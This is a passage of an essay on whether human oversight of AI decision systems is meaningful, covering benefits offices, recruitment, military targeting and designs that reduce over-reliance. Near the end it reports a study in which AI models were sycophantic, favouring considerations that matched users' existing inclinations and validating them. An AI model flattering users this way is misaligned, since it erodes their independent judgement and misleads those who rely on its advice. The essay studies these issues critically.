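Consumer law and the ban on harmful manipulation give private users some protection. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that transparency duties have applied since August 2026 to products that talk to users, whether or not they are high-risk. Companies must generally tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of them.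 These rules do little for someone who knows they are talking to a machine but has stopped forming views without it.

A benefits officer might use an AI model to assess a claim, and the claimant might use the same model to write an appeal. Once the high-risk duties apply, the officer's employer will have to make sure the officer has the training and authority to question the output. The claimant, who has more to lose and probably less training, will be entitled to know that the model is not a person.

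## Whether human oversight works

A benefits officer may have all the training and authority that the law requires and still sign whatever a system recommends. Oversight works only if the officer has a reasonable chance of correcting the system when it is wrong, for example by noticing that it has recommended refusing a valid claim and approving the claim instead. Influence over outcomes is not enough, since an officer who reversed one in ten recommendations at random would also change outcomes, mostly for the worse.

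### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control but had no detailed account of what it involved. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing, meant for civilian technology as well.

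Tracking means that a system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Its behaviour would have to differ if the reasons or the facts were different. A record of good results does not show that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it was given, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a benefits system that refuses people who miss appointments might make good decisions for years, and then refuse someone who missed an appointment because they were in hospital.

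Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" here includes the people and rules around the software. An officer who reads the hospital's letter and approves the claim can therefore supply the responsiveness that the software lacks.

Tracing requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of pilots, who normally defer to a collision avoidance system because they have only a split second to react. They cannot assess the system then, so they have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that it will let them do what they ought to do. If the engineers or inspectors they relied on did their jobs badly, those people may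 be responsible instead.

These conditions rule out some token supervision, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. But they require less of a supervisor than independent judgement does. The person who understands the system could be an engineer at the provider, so a benefits office might satisfy the tracing condition even if its officers understood very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that people may disagree about whose reasons it should track.

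Tracking can also succeed in the short term but fail in the long term. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes reasons close to an action, such as wanting to schedule a particular meeting, from more distant ones. An AI agent might book every meeting its user asked for and leave no time for the work the meetings were about. A supervisor who approved the bookings one by one would see nothing wrong.

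Kozlovski also points out that the reasons may not favour any single option. One job applicant may have more experience while another gets on better with clients, and neither may be the better choice overall. If the system simply ranks one above the other, the manager may not realise there was still a choice to make.

### What a supervisor needs

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* observes that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for practice. For someone who reviews individual decisions, it comes down to five practical conditions:

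| Condition | What the supervisor needs | What an employer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts about the case besides the system's output, and some knowledge of where the system fails | Whether the file would reveal a typical mistake |
| Skill | The ability to judge the case | How well the supervisor decides cases before seeing the output |
| Time | Long enough to read the file and think | How long a careful decision takes, compared with the time allowed |
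| Authority | The power to change the result | Whether recent overrides needed a manager's permission |
| Willingness to disagree | Readiness to object when others would prefer agreement | What happened to the last few people who objected |

A supervisor needs all five. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, describes how two of them can fail together when people review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. He says in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that the reviewers have many cases and little time, and that people may not be good at judging such cases anyway. If he is right, giving them more time would achieve little unless they also became better at the task.

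### When a supervisor makes decisions more accurate

Even a supervisor who meets all five conditions will sometimes overturn a correct output. Whether supervision improves accuracy depends on how often this happens, how many errors the system makes, and how many of them the supervisor corrects.

Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overturns. The decisions that end up right are the correct outputs that the supervisor leaves alone, plus the errors that the supervisor corrects:

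joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

This is greater than *p* only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce, so that (1 − p)c is greater than pf. Dividing both sides by f(1 − p) gives the condition:

c/f > p/(1 − p)

Suppose a supervisor corrects 60% of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs. If the system is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The supervisor corrects 30 of them and overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which raises accuracy to 96.1%. If the system is right 99% of the time, it makes 10 errors. The supervisor corrects six but overturns about 20 correct outputs, which lowers accuracy to 97.6%. This supervisor reduces accuracy whenever the system is right more than about 96.8% of the time.

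An employer cannot assume that *c* and *f*, once measured, will stay the same with a better system, because people may check less closely and become more reluctant to overturn anything.

Supervision can still help with a very accurate system if the supervisor sees mainly the doubtful cases. Suppose a system that is right 99% of the time refers 100 of its 1,000 cases for review, and these include eight of its ten errors. The same supervisor would correct about five errors and introduce about two, so accuracy would rise to 99.3%. This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and many AI systems make mistakes with high confidence.

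The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are often not equally serious. With the 99% system, the supervisor introduces about 3.3 errors for each one they correct. That could be worthwhile if they were preventing missed cancers and causing a few unnecessary scans, but not if the reverse were true.

Average accuracy can also conceal unfairness. The supervisor of the 95% system reduces wrong decisions from 50 to 39 in 1,000, but introduces 19 new mistakes. If those 19 all harmed claimants with foreign names, the office would have started to discriminate against them even though its overall accuracy had improved.

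Some reasons for having a human supervisor have little to do with error rates. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to someone who can understand them, even if the decision stays the same. A supervisor may also notice the same mistake in several files and have the system stopped, which prevents errors in cases nobody has reviewed. Where the reasons do not determine which applicant is better, there is no correct answer from which to calculate *p*.

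### An experiment with hiring and banking professionals

In an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

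The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the most. A "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

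Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. All the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They also rated the two equally fair, although the researchers had told them how each worked.

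Gaudeul and colleagues' full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended:

| Average result | Professionals alone | Professionals with fair AI | Fair AI's recommendations | Professionals with generic AI | Generic AI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums completed (hiring) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
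| Units repaid (lending) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Professionals working alone did no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their choices. The accuracy formula helps explain why. If a system picks the better applicant in 80% of pairs, and supervisors overturn 45% of its picks whether these are right or wrong, they would end up with the better applicant only 53% of the time. However, the AI's advantage may be overstated, because the researchers tested it on the same applicants they used to train it.

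Although the professionals mostly ignored the advice, it affected the pattern of their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias against Italians did not. With the generic AI, they chose Italians even less often and, according to the conference paper, began to discriminate against women. The gender effect is less clear in the full report's detailed results, where both AIs reduced the overall gap between men and women, and the reversal appeared among male professionals. In both accounts, the professionals did not filter out the generic AI's preferences. A weak influence can change the overall pattern of choices if it always pushes in the same direction while people's reasons for ignoring it vary from case to case.

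The professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred Italians or women chose more of them. AI made this tendency neither stronger nor weaker, so the fair AI did not stop people from acting on their prejudices.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the interviews suggest that someone with ample skill and authority may still be unwilling to disagree.

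Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, whereas over-reliance was the main problem in most of the laboratory experiments on automated advice. The task may partly explain the difference, because recruiters know little about who is good at adding up numbers, and they could not meet or question the applicants. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well recruiters choose people for real jobs, but better evidence that warning people about a biased system does not stop it from influencing them.

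Earlier research also found that human reviewers often do worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do best when the people alone were better than the AI. They lost accuracy when the AI alone was better, and the losses were mostly on tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something, such as a text.

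AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so human review probably now lowers accuracy in more cases than these experiments suggest. But it is a demanding standard to require a person and an AI working together to outperform the better of the two working alone. A hospital that cannot let an AI system diagnose patients by itself would do better to compare its doctors' results with and without the system.

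### What British employers were doing

In March 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, reported on automated recruitment. Most of the employers it spoke to said they used automated tools only to support decisions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* nonetheless concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. If so, these employers owed applicants more safeguards than they seemed to have.

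*When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, explains that the problem was particularly common in shortlisting. Suppose a system scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring applications. The recruiter might spend half an hour on each and reject several, but if the system has wrongly given 40 good applicants a low score, those errors go uncorrected because nobody reads the other 950 applications. The ICO therefore wants employers who rely on human involvement to provide it consistently to every candidate at the same stage.

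In a report on companies that develop recruitment software, the ICO found that employers could use suitability scores to make decisions rather than support them. The ICO notes in the later *Meaningful human involvement* that many of the providers had not designed or marketed their tools for this purpose. A provider that sells a system as decision support may therefore not know whether a person will make the decisions.

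According to Chambers' summary of the ICO report, employers can either give a person a genuine role in each decision or admit that the process is automated. The ICO does not want them to stop automating. Employers who admit to automation must give applicants the legal safeguards for automated decisions, including human review on request. They may therefore protect applicants better than employers whose recruiters approve a list at the end.

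The ICO gathered this evidence from just over 30 employers who volunteered to talk to it between March 2025 and January 2026. It did not audit them, and it cannot estimate from this sample what share of all employers have the same problem. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average, so the problem could be worse elsewhere.

### How oversight can legitimise a flawed system

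If human involvement is often nominal, requiring it may do too little good and also cause harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. Governments can then use a safeguard that does not work to justify adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and both the agencies and the companies that supply the algorithms can avoid responsibility for the harm.

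Green cites the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after considering his score from COMPAS, the tool for forecasting reoffending. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if they did not treat them as decisive and received written warnings about the tool's limits. The judge's discretion helped make the tool acceptable. But the court could not know how far a score influences a judge who believes they are exercising discretion, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not stop the generic AI from influencing the professionals.

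Green also discusses the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his photograph to a picture of a shoplifter. The match came with a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The warning did not prevent the arrest, but it made it easier to blame the detectives rather than the decision to use the software.

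Green has good evidence that people often supervise algorithms poorly. It is harder to establish that oversight policies cause governments to adopt bad algorithms, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done without those policies. Some might have rejected the algorithms, and others might have used them with no human involved.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash so that it absorbs the force and protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

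Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators how much water was left, and an indirect reading led them to think there was too much. They switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The operators had made it worse, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set it off and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The designers had built a control room that hid the information the operators needed. Elish objects that focusing on the last people to act, even when they made mistakes, conceals the responsibility of those who created the conditions in which they acted.

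The same can happen in an office. Kozlovski discusses an imaginary manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black woman's job application because an accredited system recommended it. Neither Herbert nor the applicant knows that the system is biased against Black women. The tracing condition requires Herbert to understand what the system can do, and to have the training and practical means to act on that understanding. Naming him as the responsible person does not satisfy this condition, even though he signed the rejection and is the obvious person to blame.

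A supervisor can still deserve part of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring automation. One party's negligence does not cancel out another's. Safety requires scrutiny of the company as well, because if it can leave the blame with the driver, it will have less reason to fix the faults that only it can fix.

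### The disputed role of AI at Minab

A strike in the war on Iran that began in February 2026 shows that saying a human made the final decision can leave open whether oversight worked. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a system supplied by Palantir that uses AI to recommend targets, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

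The cause is still disputed. Newsweek describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said a human makes the final decision.

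A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because several teams could have worked at once and may have prepared many of the targets in advance. To judge whether the oversight was meaningful, investigators would need to know how long each reviewer had, what they saw and what they could refuse.

Each of the suggested causes would indicate a different failure. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer with plenty of time could still have approved the strike, because the file would have contained the same mistake. If someone ignored a warning, the information existed but did not reach a person who was able and willing to act on it. Only over-reliance on AI would mean that the reviewers had checked too little. In that case, any commanders who had set too fast a pace would share the responsibility.

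Anthropic's uncertainty also raises a problem for tracing. The tracing condition requires someone to be in a position to understand both how a model is used and when it is likely to fail. A provider may understand the model's general abilities without knowing how a customer uses it, and the customer may not know when it is likely to fail.

### The case for keeping human oversight

Defenders of human oversight can point out that a poor check may still be better than none. If a system is right only 70% of the time, a supervisor who corrects 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct outputs would raise its accuracy to 86.6%. Supervision therefore improves accuracy most in weak systems, which are the ones Green worries about most.

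But this also shows how a supervisor can make a bad system look acceptable. If officials working without the system would have been right 90% of the time, the office would have done better not to buy it. An evaluation that compared only the supervised and unsupervised system would still make the supervision look very successful. An agency should therefore also compare both with what its officials can do alone, preferably before they lose practice.

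Another reply is that oversight fails because organisations spend too little on it. Clerks with 12 seconds per applicant cannot show what clerks with enough time might achieve, so evidence of failure under bad conditions should not count against all human oversight. However, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a financial reason to choose well and only 12 decisions to make, and their choices still reflected the generic AI's bias. Anyone who relies on human oversight as a safeguard should have to show that it works in the conditions where they intend to use it.

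Defenders of human oversight can also argue that people need someone to hear their case and answer for the result, even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. But this argument better supports having a capable person hear complaints than having someone sign every decision.

### Reviewing the institution as well as the decision

Green wants to move the main check from the individual supervisor to the institution that decides to use the algorithm, not to replace officials with algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all for a given kind of decision, and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

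A benefits office, for example, might run a trial before buying an AI system. Officers would decide some claims alone and others with the system, and independent assessors would check the results. The office could then estimate how many errors the officers corrected, how many they introduced and which claimants were affected. A council or parliament would see these figures before voting. If the officers could not spot the system's mistakes, the office could not cite their presence as a reason to buy it.

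Green's proposal has weaknesses. Officers in a trial know that others are watching and may check more carefully than they will two years later, so approval should probably expire unless new evidence supports it. Voters or politicians might approve an unfair system because it harms an unpopular group, so courts would still need to protect individual rights. Review takes time, and if a system is better than the existing process, the delay leaves claimants with the worse one. The proposal also concerns governments, whereas most of the employers who shortlist applicants by score are private companies, and the public doesn't vote on what they buy.

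The experts and policymakers whom Gaudeul and colleagues consulted similarly wanted organisations to monitor both compliance with the rules and the results of decisions that people make with AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both people and AI. The experiment shows why individual oversight may not be enough, but it did not test these alternatives.

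Institutional review would protect affected people better than it would protect officers' judgement. A council could vote to adopt a system on excellent evidence that it was accurate, and the officers who used it would still lose the practice they need to notice when it became inaccurate.

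## Ways to help people keep judging for themselves

If officers rarely catch a system's mistakes, their office can try changing how they work before it gives up on human oversight. It can change when officers see a recommendation, what appears beside it, which tasks they keep and how often they work without the system. Some of these measures help officers catch mistakes now, while others preserve skills they will need later.

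### Judging before seeing the advice

One safeguard is to have an officer read the claim and record a decision before seeing the system's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring and give the officer practice in judging claims.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors used them long before AI, for example by pausing to rule out another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately in some rounds, but in others they first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click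 a button.

| How often people picked the right ingredient | Without AI | With ordinary AI advice | With a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, people accepted it 64% of the time with ordinary advice and 48% of the time with a forcing design. People without AI still did far better on those meals. Forcing barely changed accuracy across all the meals, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than having to wait.

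Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the few measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements about violence. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The order may therefore matter less when the advice is good.

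Forcing people to think about a longer piece of AI work is harder. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some had to do both, and some got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, which led to less over-reliance than the what-if questions. However, neither kind reduced over-reliance significantly compared with no questions. People asked about assumptions were also the most accurate in the simple comparison but the least accurate after statistical adjustment.

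It is therefore reasonable to ask people to judge first where an error would be serious, but employers should test whether this works for their own tasks. People should usually also withhold their first view from the system, because it can steer the system's answer, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. If a doctor enters a suspected diagnosis and the AI agrees, its answer may not be an independent second opinion.

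### Searching independently after seeing the advice

People can also work independently after seeing AI suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. For each job, recruiters could look through 100 AI-recommended candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. The researchers analysed 58,765 jobs and compared how likely women and men in the database were to be contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be contacted.

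| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human selection | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters' own searches after they looked at the list | 0.88 |

Overall, recruiters who used the list and then searched reached a ratio of 0.85. This result is more encouraging than that of the European Commission's hiring experiment, in which professionals' choices reflected the AI's bias. The Danish recruiters could search beyond the AI's list, whereas the professionals in that experiment had to choose between two applicants.

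But the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. If they skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated trades, the ratio for those jobs would be lower even if the list had no effect. Equal chances of contact also don't show that recruiters found the best candidates. The study gives employers a reason to keep an independent search, but it cannot establish that seeing the AI's list first made the search fairer.

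### Explanations that people can check

Explanations can make people less likely to notice when advice is wrong, although they are meant to do the opposite. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. For example, an officer who sees three plausible reasons for refusing a claim may feel that someone has already checked the claim.

An explanation helps if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). People had to find the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it.

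The highlighted route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Small mazes were easy enough to solve without it. A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", was no better than no explanation, because it took so much effort to follow through the maze. In the clearest version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

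In a benefits office, the explanation "income too high" is hard to check if the officer has to search the file for the relevant figures. If the explanation links to the payslip and shows the calculation, checking might take half a minute. A list of factors with numerical weights would be much less useful, because the officer cannot tell whether a weight of 0.4 is right.

Even a good explanation only helps people check what it covers. If the system overlooked a hospital letter, a link to the payslip will not show that the letter was missed. Not every visual explanation works like the highlighted route, either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

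Another approach is to give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a way to help people reach their own conclusions. But the choice of which options to mention can still steer people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI merely listed treatment plans for clinicians to consider. When its suggestions were poor, 17.8% of these clinicians' decisions matched one of them, compared with 1.8% among clinicians without AI. People given a list of options therefore need a clear invitation to look for others, and probably time to do so.

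### Warnings of likely failure

A warning can draw people's attention to the cases where a system is most likely to be wrong. Just showing the system's confidence seems to achieve little. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures with no effect, and in the meals experiment people did no better when the AI showed its confidence.

Buijsman and colleagues propose more specific warnings, which they call defeaters because they give people a reason to doubt an output. A system could flag a case that differs greatly from its training data, since it is more likely to fail there. It could also flag information that it did not take into account, as when a system that looks for opioid addiction highlights prescriptions from a vet. Such warnings would address the lack of failure signals more directly than telling doctors to be careful, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they still need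 testing.

The time it takes to find each mistake depends on how many warnings are false. Imagine that a benefits system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 claims and flags 100 claims, including 30 of the mistakes. If officers spend ten extra minutes on each flagged claim, they need nearly 17 hours to find those 30 mistakes, or about 33 minutes per mistake. The other 20 mistakes are among the 900 claims without a warning, which officers may now check less carefully. Frequent false warnings can also lead people to ignore all warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes this problem among physicians.

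A system can also decline to give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people making financial decisions sometimes saw "No advice available". Withholding advice makes people judge for themselves in difficult cases. But they might reasonably assume that any advice they get is reliable, which would be dangerous if the system often failed to detect its own mistakes.

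### Giving people a task of their own

Buijsman and colleagues think that, instead of adding warnings, it is often better to change people's role so that correcting an AI is no longer their main task. In one study they cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when AI wrote the first draft of a report than when the consultants wrote it themselves.

They contrast this with a Swedish study of breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists examine each scan. The researchers replaced one with an AI system that worked independently, and either the radiologist or the AI could flag a possible cancer. This saved work and found more cancers. The remaining radiologist still examined the whole scan and so kept practising.

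A person and an AI are less likely to miss the same things if they judge independently. If a radiologist misses 20% of cancers, an AI misses 15%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss only 3% of cancers. But false alarms also add up. If each flags 5% of healthy patients, nearly 10% get at least one flag, and someone has to decide which of them need more tests. If that person just trusts the AI, much of the benefit of a second judgement is lost.

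AI can also support a person without taking over the task. Buijsman and colleagues describe cars that nudge the steering wheel and change the pressure in the accelerator pedal while the driver keeps driving. Drivers reacted as quickly as they did without this help. In a benefits office, AI could find missing documents and add up income, while an officer judged whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. Officers would keep the skill most relevant to contested claims, but this would save less time than having the AI recommend the whole decision.

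Protecting authenticity calls for different measures, because someone can stay skilled while absorbing a system's values. Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to reflect on what they want. A writing assistant could ask users for their main point before suggesting any sentences. Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to different users' values, rather than the reverse. However, a system that adapts too readily may just tell people what they already think.

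### Keeping skills in use

If AI has to do most of a task, people can still practise it without AI at other times. Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for high-risk tasks that people and AI do together. They compare this to the training pilots and doctors must complete to maintain their skills. Practice matters most for people who are still learning.

Real cases make good practice but expose other people to the trainee's mistakes. A benefits office could have officers decide a few claims alone, then compare their answers with the system's before making the decisions final. This protects claimants and gives officers feedback. Old claims with known outcomes are safer still, and the office can choose rare or difficult ones that an officer might not otherwise see for years. They are less useful for practising conversations with claimants or learning to notice that a document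 is missing.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose drills in which an organisation deliberately gives staff incorrect AI advice to see whether they recognise the error. Hunter and colleagues argue that drills should become standard practice and discuss their use in health care. Airports already use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to test security staff.

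Planted errors also help an office estimate how many real mistakes it is missing:

estimated number of mistakes = mistakes caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

If an officer catches 30 real mistakes and 60% of planted errors, there were probably about 50 real mistakes in total. If the officer later catches 30 real mistakes but only 30% of planted errors, the total is probably about 100. The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and there are a fair number of them. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

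The office must make sure a planted error never affects a real claimant. It should tell staff that it runs drills, though not when, and use the results to improve training and workloads. If it punishes people who miss a planted error, they may start rejecting good advice to be safe.

### Training, time and permission to disagree

Employers often respond to over-reliance on AI with a course on its limits, which also helps them meet their legal duty to support AI literacy. There is little evidence that this is enough. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results on whether AI-specific training compensates for the lack of signals that an AI system has failed. According to Buçinca and colleagues, research in medicine suggests that forcing functions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias does.

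Letting people experience automation failures may work better than describing the failures to them. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had met rare failures in training later checked the system's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Training should also cover the work itself, because people in the emissions experiment missed most of the errors that took specialist knowledge to spot.

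Skilled people still need enough time, so an office can measure how long careful officers take to review claims and base workloads on that rather than on the number of claims that arrive. Rewards matter too. Participants in the maze studies over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. An employer that rewards only the number of cases closed encourages its staff to over-rely.

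Disagreeing with the system should take no more effort than agreeing with it. If approval takes one click and an override requires a form and a manager's signature, a tired officer has good reason to approve. The office could ask for a short reason in both cases and review random samples of each. It should also protect officers from punishment for reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong, because changes to the screen can't make up for a lack of such protection.

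An office that runs a trial before buying a system should test these arrangements too, for example by randomly assigning officers to different screens and giving them the same claims. If the system is right 95% of the time, a sample of 200 ordinary claims would contain only about ten mistakes, so the office would need to add claims it knows the system gets wrong. It should repeat the test a year later.

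### Chatbots that support reasoning

Private users have no employer to redesign their work, so they depend largely on how companies design chatbots. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, a chatbot can ask how much they have saved, set out the best case for each choice and point out which facts could change the answer, instead of simply recommending that they leave. The person then has reasons to weigh and can notice if the chatbot has misunderstood what they care about.

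Not every question needs this treatment, since someone who asks for a train time doesn't want a discussion of their priorities. Hints can be better than answers for people who want to learn, as the school experiment with the AI tutor suggested. More information may help people who want to check an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a study in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which a complete worked solution reduced reliance on wrong answers more than a partial one did.

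Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models should treat users' thinking. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepted reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for computer code without wanting to learn to write it. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set a default goal of informing users rather than influencing them, and told models not to flatter users. Anthropic's rule deals more directly with dependence, because a chatbot could inform someone without influencing them, giving accurate, neutral answers for years, while that person gradually stopped thinking questions through.

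Models may not follow the rules written for them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI was more likely to mention a consideration if it favoured what the user was already inclined to do. Users who received more validating messages moved further towards their initial view. Even so, AI advice brought people's choices closer together overall, especially when it raised more facts, so it did more than repeat their opinions. Researchers could test compliance more directly by giving a chatbot the same dilemma from users with opposite inclinations and comparing the arguments it raises.

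Companies also have a commercial reason to break such rules, since users in Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations tended to prefer the worrying ones. Users can protect themselves a little by asking for the strongest argument on each side before they reveal which side they favour.

### Redesigning a caseworker's day

The following example combines several of these safeguards. The figures are invented, and no experiment has tested this exact combination.

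A benefits officer handles 40 claims a day with an AI system, spending ten minutes on each instead of the 25 it would take without AI. The screen opens with the system's recommendation and a large "approve" button, and the file is behind a separate tab. The system recommends refusing about ten of the 40 claims.

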